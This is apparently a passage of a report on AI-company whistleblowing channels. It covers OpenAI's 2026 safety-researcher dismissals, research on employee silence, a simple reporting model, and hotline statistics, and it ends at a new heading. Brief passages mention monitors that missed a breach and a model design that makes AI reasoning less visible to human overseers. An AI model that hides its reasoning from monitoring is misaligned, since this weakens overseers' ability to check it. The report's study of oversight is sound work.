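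The breach makes the employees look right, and OpenAI's own later work gives them some support. In late October, the company said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it. That was an easy test, because the engineers who built the monitors knew about the breach they had missed. Executives at a large AI company also probably hear many warnings, and newspapers have little reason to report the ones that weren't followed by an accident. An outsider would need to see the unreported warnings too to judge how well OpenAI's executives respond to warnings in general.

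Representative Greg Casar, the letter's lead author, had written to OpenAI before. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply to him left out the two employees' warnings. The same kind of omission could keep a warning from a board.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. After the Hugging Face breach, the company had let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

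The Free Press Journal, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, traces the dismissals to a September article about a new OpenAI model, Astra. The article described a design that improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI suspected a leak. That month its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin, the company reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

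All three deny leaking the design or sharing confidential information with outsiders. Each says OpenAI gave a different reason.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company put nothing in writing and didn't tell him which messages were the problem. "Talking to METR was my job," he said (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

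Balesni had been promoting an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak and two colleagues say in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni says someone told him in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

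Wang's case concerns her access to an executive's email, which the executive had given her for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

OpenAI says of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

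OpenAI says its policies are clear, but the three write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". If the rules were still changing, all three could have acted in good faith and still done something OpenAI considered forbidden. For example, it is unclear whether the rules allowed the chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI had let Redwood examine some of its records, so it had presumably approved some contact with the group, but neither side has shown what that approval covered or what the chats contained.

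OpenAI had reasons to be strict that were unrelated to silencing critics. Its model designs are valuable, and disappearing messages make a leak hard to trace. Authorities had also recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. But a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively, firing outspoken people for something it overlooks in others. Checking for that would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. The House Democrats sought part of this information when they asked the company to say by November 13 whether it had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups.

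Advocates for whistleblowers have been less cautious. In an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) note that Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators less than three weeks before the dismissals. They conclude that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then punished people for allegedly doing so. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but the claim about punishment depends mostly on what Korbak and Balesni say the company told them, and OpenAI denies it. Koch has a stake in the argument because he works for AIWI.

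In their published accounts, none of the three researchers says they had filed a report with OpenAI's Compliance team or its anonymous line before losing their job. They describe arguing openly inside the company and working closely with outsiders. Nobody has therefore established that they lost their jobs in retaliation for a report. The case still matters for OpenAI's reporting channels, because the company's policy asks staff to raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of work if they can. If staff become afraid to argue in meetings, that main channel stops working, and the number of hotline reports may not change.

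### How unclear rules can silence colleagues

Korbak and colleagues wrote mainly about the people who still work at OpenAI. They argued that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal.

Imagine that the engineer who found the empty results folder works there and often talks to an outside evaluator. No rule about reporting has changed, but she has seen colleagues who talked to evaluators lose their jobs, and the company has told her only that they mishandled sensitive information. She can't tell whether the problem was the messaging app they used, the subject, the recipient or a missing permission, so she avoids anything similar. She stops calling the evaluator, although nobody has told her to. Later she hesitates to send a director the test results, because someone might decide that those were sensitive too.

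In this account, vagueness about why employees were fired does more damage than the severity of the punishment. If OpenAI had said that someone sent a particular design document to a particular outsider, other employees would know what to avoid and could carry on with the rest of their work. The company may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but it could still publish general rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, which is one of the things the three asked for. The research leader's assurance that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns is no substitute for such rules, because staff can't learn from it which ways of raising a concern are safe.

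Wang's story could have the narrower effect of making employees who believe it hesitate to report their own near misses. By her account, she made a small mistake, reported it within minutes and was later told it was the reason for her dismissal. Companies need near-miss reports to find weak points, such as an IT department that leaves access open.

The evidence that colleagues did fall silent is weak. The three were arguing their own case from outside the company, only a week after their dismissal. Nobody has published a comparison of how freely OpenAI's staff raised concerns before and after October 1. In late November, Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for an article about safety debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, so the dismissals hadn't silenced everyone. But the sources were unnamed, and some may not have worked at OpenAI. People might also talk anonymously to a journalist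 because they no longer feel safe arguing openly at work.

The three sent their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They wrote it after losing their jobs, and it is largely about the dismissals, so its timing doesn't show that they had avoided the overseers until then. Balesni says he had already been in touch with board members about his work. By October they were former employees, whom OpenAI's reporting policy does not list among the people it covers, so they had no promised process or deadline to rely on.

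None of the three bodies appears to have replied publicly, though the committee may have answered privately or started an unannounced inquiry. Management did reply. The day before the researchers posted their letter on X, the research leader sent staff a memo saying the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, and OpenAI made a public statement the day after the post. Other employees could see that the letter was addressed to the overseers and concerned a decision by management, but the only answer they could see came from management.

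### Petitions, resignations and leaks to the press

OpenAI's staff expressed concern in many other ways in 2026. Most of these acts have explanations other than staff having given up on internal channels.

The largest staff effort was Pacing the Frontier, a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it after the Hugging Face breach in July, according to NPR, including 394 from OpenAI, according to the letter by the three researchers. The signers wanted a change across the whole industry, which no compliance officer could have made. They didn't need to give the board new information, and a petition could show how many people shared their view, which a confidential report could not.

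The signatures show that hundreds of OpenAI employees were willing to take a position on safety that summer. Signing took less courage than reporting a superior would. The signatories acted as a group and accused no individual, and Altman himself has since called for a slowdown. An employee could sign the petition and still be afraid to report a manager who skipped a test.

The reasons for resignations vary more. In February, a researcher left OpenAI over its plan for advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in an essay for The New York Times, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company's leaders had chosen that strategy, so they would have learned nothing new from an internal report. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with dire warnings about where the technology was heading. The Hugging Face breach contributed to that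 decision, and no reporting channel inside Anthropic could have fixed OpenAI's monitoring.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI after three and a half years is harder to interpret. On October 3 he published an essay in The Atlantic that called the company's culture "broken" and argued that major AI companies are not careful enough and should adopt safety standards like those of nuclear power and aviation, according to 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Reporting channels handle judgements about a whole company poorly because there is no single incident to investigate. He may have made the same argument internally for years. OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. It had also recently delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. So safety objections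 could still delay a launch, at least when the head of safety systems shared them.

Other people left without a public explanation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI had lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The teams responsible for aligning its most powerful models were also going through a messy reorganisation. These departures shouldn't be counted as protests, but they can still weaken a reporting channel, because an engineer who usually took her worries to a trusted senior colleague has to work out whom to tell once that colleague leaves.

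In the same week in February, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Even if her account is right, the problem was retaliation against someone who spoke up, not a reporting channel that nobody used.

The best evidence that staff have lost faith in management comes from the people who spoke to Mills. Researchers and other employees said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Employees who believe this have little reason to expect that reporting a concern to executives will change anything. But Mills's article also describes lively debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to release their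 strongest models, or to train new ones at all, so staff were evidently still raising concerns while doubting that it would help. Both companies deny being indifferent to the risks. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

Employees can also use both internal and external routes. In *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies*, AIWI says it expects staff to flag most risks internally first. The employees who warned about monitoring went to executives months before their warnings appeared in the press, and Balesni says he worked with board members and outside groups at the same time. Going public therefore shows that a person was dissatisfied with the outcome or wanted a wider audience. It would be evidence of a failed channel if the person had tried to tell the overseer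 but the message never arrived, or if they had stayed silent inside the company because they expected punishment or no response. For most of the 2026 cases, the public record doesn't show whether either of these happened.

### What staff say about the channels

Surveys could reach staff who never report anything or talk to a journalist, but very few have been done at AI companies. AIWI has interviewed current and former insiders and says that many of them don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. Its summary, published in the same appeal to companies, doesn't say how many people AIWI interviewed or how it found them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common these problems are across the workforce.

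One insider answered that they did not feel well informed about the company's whistleblowing procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". The discomfort makes sense, since asking how to report a concern suggests that you have one. A company that waits for questions will therefore hear few of them and may assume that everyone knows the procedure. Regular notices to all staff, which SB 53 requires for covered employees, avoid this problem because nobody has to ask.

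Another insider expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A ban on retaliation does little to ease that fear, because an employee who is no longer invited to meetings will struggle to prove why. The remark also suggests that publicized dismissals like those of October 2026 may not be what keeps most employees quiet. But this is one person's expectation, and that person may not have tried the channels.

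AIWI and Coventry University have since set up an anonymous online survey on how staff raise concerns, what stops them and how companies evaluate those concerns. It is open to any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI or xAI. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results or a sample size yet.

When the results come out, the respondents may not be typical of AI company staff, because people choose whether to take the survey. People with a grievance have more reason to take part, while the most frightened may stay away even though AIWI promises not to record their IP addresses. AIWI says it recruits through "verified entry points", without explaining what these are, and includes questions that only someone who works at these companies should be able to answer, which may keep impostors out. Respondents don't have to name their employer,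 and AIWI says it will not compare companies, so the survey could identify common obstacles but won't show whether OpenAI's staff trust their channel less than Anthropic's staff trust theirs.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least four companies stated, in answer to questions about their own systems, that their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they are not certain. These answers help in comparing policies, but the insider who felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures could work at any of the four.

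No leading AI company appears to publish how many reports its channels receive, although AIWI says that many companies elsewhere publish statistics on outcomes. OpenAI could check part of what the three researchers claimed by comparing the number and content of reports it received in the months before and after October 1. It would have to look beyond the records of Compliance and the anonymous line, because those never included concerns raised in launch meetings and so wouldn't show whether staff had stopped raising them there.

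## Theories of why employees stop reporting

Few AI company staff have answered surveys about speaking up, but researchers have studied employee silence in other workplaces for decades. They disagree about how much employees weigh the consequences before speaking up, and about whether more of them stay quiet because they are afraid or because they think speaking up would be futile.

### Speaking up as a calculation

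In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Leaving is often easy, while voice takes time and effort and may not work. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice longer to have an effect.

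In Hirschman's theory, reporting can decline without anyone being silenced. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the most likely to complain effectively. Once they have gone, managers hear less about what is wrong. A survey of the remaining staff might find little fear and few concerns. The departures of senior safety staff from OpenAI in 2026 could have had this effect, although most of them did not say publicly why they left.

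*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article by the management researchers Near and Miceli, predicts that easy exit has the opposite effect. An employee who could find another job depends less on her employer, so she should be more willing to report. Both effects may be real. A safety researcher with three job offers risks less by accusing her boss, but she can also take one of the offers and leave without reporting.

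Near and Miceli count reports made inside an organisation as whistleblowing, and divide the process into four decisions. The observer decides whether what she saw is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and whether to punish her. They draw on expectancy theory to explain the decision to report. In that theory, people weigh each possible outcome by how likely and how desirable it is. The engineer who found the empty results folder would consider how likely a report is to get the test run, how much she wants that, and how reporting might harm her.

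One theory is that employees' experience of a channel can lead them to stop using it. When a company publicises a channel, staff may infer that its leaders want to hear about problems, but they will stop believing this if they doubt that the recipient can change anything. Near and Miceli expect this doubt to come from what happened to earlier whistleblowers, the backlog of complaints and the stated views of top management. If managers have tolerated wrongdoing and punished the people who reported it, employees learn to do nothing the next time they see it.

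Near and Miceli predict that employees will report outside the company when internal complaints have failed, when they fear the result of complaining internally, or when they don't know how to. In case studies from 1981 that they cite, most corporate whistleblowers thought they were helping their employer. They tried internal routes first and went public only after being rebuffed and punished. Reports to a board might therefore stop some time before the board hears from a regulator.

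### Shared beliefs and old habits

A theory of individual choices does not easily explain why most of a company's employees would fall silent together. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 article, Morrison and Milliken trace this silence to managers. Many managers feel threatened by criticism, especially from subordinates. Some also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers seldom ask for opinions and show annoyance at bad news. Employees talk to each other about this and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both.

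The belief that speaking up is risky or pointless can go well beyond the facts. If someone voices dissent and then misses an expected promotion, colleagues may decide that she lost it for speaking out. If managers ignore a few suggestions, staff may conclude that they ignore all of them. Morrison and Milliken expect such beliefs to form most easily among similar people who depend on each other's work and stay in the organisation for a long time. A close-knit safety team fits most of that description, so one member's bad experience could quickly change what the whole team expects.

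Morrison and Milliken predict that silence, once established, will sustain itself. Managers may mistake it for agreement. Employees who feel shut out become less committed, which seems to confirm their managers' low opinion of them. If management later asks for honest feedback, staff may be cynical about the request. Morrison and Milliken suggest that bringing in new top managers can signal a break with the past, if action backs up the new message.

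The theory that managers' fears cause employees to stay silent rests mostly on argument. In a later interview study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 85% of participants had stayed silent about a concern, according to Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. This suggests that silence is common, but it does not show that managers' fears caused it.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, study beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate, and that may predate their current job. They interviewed employees of a large corporation and found that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. They then used a survey to test how widely people held these beliefs. In two further studies, they developed questionnaire measures of five of the beliefs, and these measures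 helped to predict silence beyond what other factors could explain.

The five beliefs include unwritten rules against going over the boss's head, embarrassing the boss in public, and raising a problem without solid data or a solution. Employees who follow such rules may not feel afraid. To them, "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place", as Detert and Edmondson write in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*. Glassenberg's Harvard dissertation, *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012), says people internalise these beliefs over time from dealings with authority.

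If employees bring these rules with them, they may underuse a channel from its first day, however well the company runs it. The theory is therefore better at explaining why reporting is low than why it falls. It also suggests a problem with hotlines, which require employees to go around the boss when they have learned not to. In Near and Miceli's theory, an engineer estimates her chances and then decides, but in Detert and Edmondson's she may never make that estimate, so better odds won't move her until reporting seems a normal part of her job.

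### Fear or futility

Near and Miceli suggest that employees first consider whether a report would work. If it seems unlikely to, "potential retaliation becomes irrelevant". They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% named effectiveness as one of the two factors that would most motivate them to report, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Morrison and Milliken do not rank futility and fear of retaliation. Detert and Edmondson emphasise risk, though often risk that employees don't consciously weigh.

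The same agency, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, ran a larger survey in 2010 and reported the results in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). 54% of respondents said that believing nothing would be done would affect, to some or a great extent, their decision about whether to report, and 37% said the same about the prospect of being suspended, demoted or fired.

The most common concern in that survey, ahead of fear and futility, was having sufficient proof, which 74% said would affect their decision. This resembles Detert and Edmondson's unwritten rule about solid data. Similarly, Miceli and Near (1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations for *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, and found that those who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and they had convincing evidence.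 The engineer might hesitate simply because she can't rule out that someone saved the results in a different folder.

In surveys about more ordinary problems, respondents also cite futility more often than fear. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents said they had withheld information about problems or ideas because sharing it seemed pointless, and 20% because they feared personal consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from a Harvard Business Review article, along with a study of a large multinational where futility was 1.8 times as common as fear. Detert, Burris and Harrison's percentages are almost the same and probably come from the Cornell survey, so they aren't separate confirmation.

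However, when Milliken and her colleagues interviewed 40 employees, the belief that speaking up would make no difference was only the third most common reason for silence, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

These findings apply imperfectly to AI companies. Employees are seldom fired for suggesting a change to workflow, and federal employees usually have more job security than staff at a private firm. The 2010 survey also asked about a hypothetical future case, and it is easier to tell a surveyor that management wouldn't listen than to admit being afraid. The ranking also depends on the questionnaire. The federal survey listed many separate fears, from dismissal to losing the goodwill of co-workers, so the share who worried about at least one could be higher than 54%.

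Fear of retaliation and the belief that reporting is futile are hard to separate. An employee who sees a colleague punished for reporting learns that reporting is dangerous, and may also conclude that management doesn't want to fix the problem. But the two probably develop at different speeds. One publicised dismissal can frighten a whole workforce within a week, while a sense of futility can build slowly as reports go unanswered, without any event that a board would notice. Futility is therefore the better explanation for a gradual decline in reporting, even if fear keeps more people silent overall.

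### A small model of lost belief

A simple model can show how unanswered reports might lead someone to stop. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that an employee reports a problem if

*qB > c + rL*

Here *q* is the employee's estimate of the chance that a report will lead to action, and *B* is how much she values that action. On the other side, *c* is the effort of reporting, *r* is the chance of retaliation and *L* is how much retaliation would harm her. Both this model and Near and Miceli's theory weight outcomes by their likelihood. In the model, a good chance of success can make up for a high risk of retaliation, whereas in their theory the employee first decides whether a report is likely to succeed.

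If *B* is 100, *c* is 10, *r* is 0.1 and *L* is 200, the right-hand side is 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 30, so she reports as long as *q* is above 0.3.

She has to estimate *q* from experience. A beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability, describes her belief with two numbers that work like counts of successful and failed reports. She starts at Beta(2,2), as if she had already seen two reports succeed and two fail. Her estimate of *q* is the mean, the first number divided by the sum of both, which starts at 0.5. A report that visibly leads to action adds one to the first number, and a report with no visible result adds one to the second.

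| Reports sent | Estimate if none has a visible result | Estimate if only the second visibly leads to action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

After three reports with no visible result, her belief is Beta(2,5), which puts her estimate just below the threshold, and she stops reporting. If one of the three visibly led to action, her belief is Beta(3,4) and she continues. But three more reports with no visible result would lower her estimate to 0.30, and she would stop.

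In this model, action that staff never hear about has the same effect as no action. Even if management fixed all three problems, the employee's estimate still falls to 0.29 if nobody tells her. This result depends on her taking silence to mean inaction. If she knew that the company often fixed problems without telling staff, her estimate would fall more slowly. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for telling staff the outcome of a safety concern, so staff there could stop reporting for this reason even if the Compliance team is conscientious. Experiments on feedback can test whether real employees react this way.

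An employee who stops reporting also stops learning whether reports lead to action. If a new head of compliance began acting visibly on nine reports out of ten, her estimate would stay at 0.29, because she no longer sends the reports that would correct it. Experience soon corrects an employee who is too optimistic, but not one who is too pessimistic to report. Bad luck alone can therefore reduce the use of a channel. If a company visibly acts on half of all reports, chosen at random, one employee in eight will see no result from her first three and give up. If some of her colleagues still report, seeing one of them succeed could bring her back, since counting that success like one of her own would raise her estimate to 0.375.

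Stronger protection against retaliation lowers the employee's threshold for reporting but doesn't make her more confident that anyone will act. If a new law halves *r* to 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.2. Her estimate of 0.29 is now above the threshold, so she starts reporting again. This gives management another chance to show her that reporting works, but if her next three reports also go unanswered, her estimate falls to 0.2, at Beta(2,8), and she stops again.

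Fear can also stop an employee from reporting, even if she still thinks a report is as likely to lead to action as before. If she comes to think the chance of retaliation is 0.2, the threshold for reporting rises to a 0.5 chance of action, and even a newcomer who starts with that belief stays silent. Unexplained dismissals like those at OpenAI in October 2026 could have this effect on many employees at once.

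### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out duty. In the federal survey of 2010, 97% of respondents said that a danger to people's lives would be important to their decision to report, a higher share than for any other consideration. A larger *B* can account for part of this. If she values action at 1,000 instead of 100, she reports at any estimate above 0.03. But some people would report a danger whatever the odds, because they would be ashamed not to. Hirschman later pointed out that the cost of voice can become a benefit when people find the effort worthwhile in itself. If so, staff would keep reporting grave dangers for some time after they stopped reporting near misses and minor lapses, and a board that counted only serious reports would notice the decline late.

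In the model, each employee also learns only from her own reports. If Morrison and Milliken are right, she learns from everyone's stories, including exaggerated ones. Thirty people could then stop reporting after one colleague's three reports go unanswered. Shared beliefs could also help reporting recover, since publicising one report that led to a fix might persuade people who had stopped to start again.

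Staff turnover could hide the problem. Newcomers haven't yet been ignored, so a fast-growing company could receive a steady number of reports even though its longest-serving staff, who know the systems best, have stopped reporting. Turnover could also make the problem worse if the people who leave are the ones who cared most, as Hirschman expected. Newcomers also may not start at 0.5 if they bring with them the unwritten rules that Detert and Edmondson describe.

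Finally, unanswered reports are accidents in the model, but some managers benefit when employees stay silent. A manager who skipped a test has a reason to want reports about skipped tests to stop, and in the model, the manager can achieve this by leaving three of them unanswered, without any threat or punishment. Morrison and Milliken think managers can also discourage reports unintentionally, because they find criticism hard to hear. Employees can't tell whether the discouragement is deliberate, and a ban on retaliation covers neither case, because nobody has retaliated.

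## What hotline statistics show about use and disuse

If employees give up after their reports go unanswered, the number of reports should fall. Hotline vendors and at least one regulator have collected report counts from many organisations. A board can compare its own channel with these counts, but they are poor evidence of how much staff trust a channel, and the largest collection leaves out channels that hardly anyone uses.

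### The NAVEX benchmark

NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for handling reports, publishes annual benchmarks based on its customers' anonymised records. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations, which together have about 77 million employees. For most measures, NAVEX calculates a figure for each organisation and takes the median, so a huge retailer counts no more than a firm of 900 people.

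The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest median NAVEX has recorded. The median was around 1.40 before the pandemic, fell to 1.26 in 2021 and was 1.57 in both 2023 and 2024. The middle half of organisations ranged from 0.71 to 4.36, so a rate of half or double the median is not unusual. A tenth of organisations received more than 13.6.

NAVEX leaves out every organisation that received fewer than 10 reports in the year, for statistical accuracy, since percentages calculated from three reports would mean little. But the cut-off also removes channels that staff have stopped or nearly stopped using, which matter most for a study of disuse. If an organisation's reports fell from 40 a year to six, it would drop out of the data and the published median would, if anything, go up.

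The cut-off also inflates the rates of small organisations. One with 500 employees needs at least 2 reports per 100 employees to be included, while one with 4,000 needs only 0.25. Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees had a median of 3.27, while the medians of the larger size groups have stayed between about 0.9 and 1.4 since 2022. The cut-off probably explains much of this gap. For an AI company with 4,000 staff, a rate near 1 is probably a fairer comparison than 1.65.

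A company's rate also depends on which reports it records. The median rate was 2.36 for organisations that logged reports from every source, including emails and conversations with managers, and 1.06 for those that logged only hotline and web form reports. A company's rate could therefore double when it starts recording conversations, even if staff speak up no more than before.

NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) divides the same data by the location of headquarters. The median was 1.86 in North America, 0.83 in Asia-Pacific and 0.77 in Europe. (South America's was 2.85, but the data include few organisations there.) Differences in record-keeping don't explain the gap between North America and Europe, because among organisations that log every source the median was above 2.5 in North America and 0.95 in Europe. European organisations also took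 about twice as long to close a case, 51 days against 26. Employment law and workplace habits differ between the regions too, so slow handling may not be why Europeans report less. About 93% of the reports went to organisations based in North America, so the global figures mostly reflect that region.

About half of all reports concern workplace conduct, such as incivility, harassment and discrimination. None of NAVEX's 24 types of report is for AI safety. The nearest is perhaps product quality and safety, which made up 0.69% of reports. At organisations with very low reporting rates, accounting complaints make up an unusually large share of reports and workplace conduct a small one. Staff there may think the hotline is only for fraud. An AI company could have the same problem if its engineers think the compliance line is for expense claims and harassment.

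### What happens to the reports

At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. NAVEX's system lets anonymous reporters come back to answer questions and read replies, but only 31% returned. That was up from 26% in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36%. Some of the rest may have had nothing to add, but none of them would have answered an investigator's follow-up questions or seen any feedback. If the engineer who found the empty results folder reported it anonymously and never checked back, she would have no more evidence that reporting works than if the company had ignored her.

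At the median organisation, investigators found 44% of allegations to be wholly or partly correct. The rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Both figures exclude cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which is more likely when they can't reach the person who made the report. So the true gap between named and anonymous reports may be wider.

Companies upheld only 16% of retaliation complaints, far below the overall rate. This may be because subtle retaliation is hard to prove, or because companies are poor judges of their own conduct. The statistics don't show which explanation is right, and an employee who hears the figure may not care.

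The median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. NAVEX suggests several possible reasons, including heavier workloads and more complicated cases, but doesn't settle on one. Short closure times can also make a channel seem to work better than it does. Depending on the category, organisations closed 15% to 25% of reports on the day they arrived, and NAVEX warns that many of these are still open in another department. A compliance officer who forwards the engineer's message to the product team and marks it closed would shorten the company's average closure time.

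### Companies that receive no reports

Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), did look at silent channels. For its Report 827 (ASIC, 2025), it asked 134 companies about their whistleblower programmes. It set quotas for industry, size and stock-market listing, and picked companies mostly at random to fill them. ASIC did not check the figures the companies supplied.

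Between July 2024 and June 2025, 30 of the companies (22%) received no reports at all. Seventeen of these had fewer than 1,000 employees, so a year without a report could easily be chance, but six had more than 2,500. The median rate across the whole sample was 0.22 reports per 100 employees, less than a seventh of NAVEX's. Thirteen companies received nearly 74% of all reports.

ASIC cautions against comparing its median directly with NAVEX's. It counted only reports made through designated whistleblower channels, whereas many NAVEX customers log complaints made through any channel. ASIC's sample also includes companies with few or no reports. The effect of including them is clearest among small companies, which have the highest rates in NAVEX's data and the lowest in ASIC's.

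ASIC advises companies with few or no reports to ask whether staff know about the programme and trust it, whether reporting is easy and safe, and whether the company records reports correctly. It accepts that a company may receive few reports because managers resolve problems early or the business carries little risk. But 30% of the companies never reviewed whether their programme was effective, so some of them would have had no way to tell whether a lack of reports meant the programme was failing.

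### Do better programmes cause more reports?

Companies with more developed programmes received more reports. The median reporting rate was 0.32 at companies with a dedicated reporting webpage and 0.05 at those without one. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, it was 0.45 where staff had regular training on the programme, 0.19 where they were trained only on joining, and 0.05 where they had no training. Large companies that had asked staff in the past year for feedback on the programme or on speaking up had a median of 0.59, compared with 0.25 for those that had not. Companies with a webpage, regular training or staff feedback had the higher median in every size group, but training only on joining made no consistent difference.

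ASIC concludes from the training figures that well-informed, confident employees are more likely to speak up. This is plausible, since people can't use a channel they haven't heard of, but a single year's survey can't establish it. A company that already gets many reports has good reason to build a webpage and train people to use it. Leaders who want to hear bad news may both pay for training and treat reporters well, and the good treatment could be what encourages people to report. A webpage also records every report automatically, while a conversation with a manager may go unrecorded, so better record-keeping could explain part of the higher number of reports.

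ASIC found that companies that used an outside firm to receive reports had higher reporting rates. Those firms tended to provide webpages and hotlines too, and almost all of the difference disappeared when ASIC compared companies that offered the same channels. The higher rates therefore may not mean that staff prefer to talk to an outsider.

Some of the comparisons also involve very few companies. Of the 53 companies with at least 5,000 employees, 81% had regular training, which leaves about ten split between training at the start and no training. Across industries, better practices didn't consistently go with higher rates. Mining had the best practices and the highest median rate, 1.41, but manufacturing ranked third for practices and had a median of only 0.05.

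Regular training and a visible webpage probably raise reporting somewhat, since the pattern holds at every company size and has an obvious explanation. How much is unknown, and measuring the effect would require a field experiment that assigns the training to some workplaces and not others.

### More reports, fewer lawsuits

Executives often regard reports as bad news. In NAVEX's *Research*, an article on a study of its customers' data, the researchers say many leadership teams told them of a "goal" of zero reports. A company can reach that goal simply by not telling staff about the hotline.

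Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether a busy reporting channel is a bad sign, and summarised their results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They had records from more than 900 public companies, without names or the text of reports, and used three measures of how active each company's system was, including the number of reports from employees. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019) puts the sample at 1,000 companies and nearly two million reports.

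Companies that used their reporting systems more had less legal trouble afterwards. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less paid in settlements in the following year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Audit Analytics also reports lower government fines. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with active internal channels had more reports made to regulators.

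Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which is evidence that a high count does not mainly reflect how much is wrong at a company. Stubben and Welch suggest that reports let managers deal with problems before they reach a court.

The study shows only an association, however, and well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Companies that used their systems actively were older and more profitable, and in a subsample of large companies the better-governed ones used them more. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences like these, but not for managers' honesty. Stubben and Welch go further than their data allow when they conclude that more reports indicate an effort by management to deal with problems early.

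Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that an AI company's safety staff worry about, since a company could skip tests for years without being sued. The study covers theft, harassment and false accounts, where a problem usually has a victim who can complain. It can't show that more reports would prevent a rare disaster.

### What a fall in reports can mean

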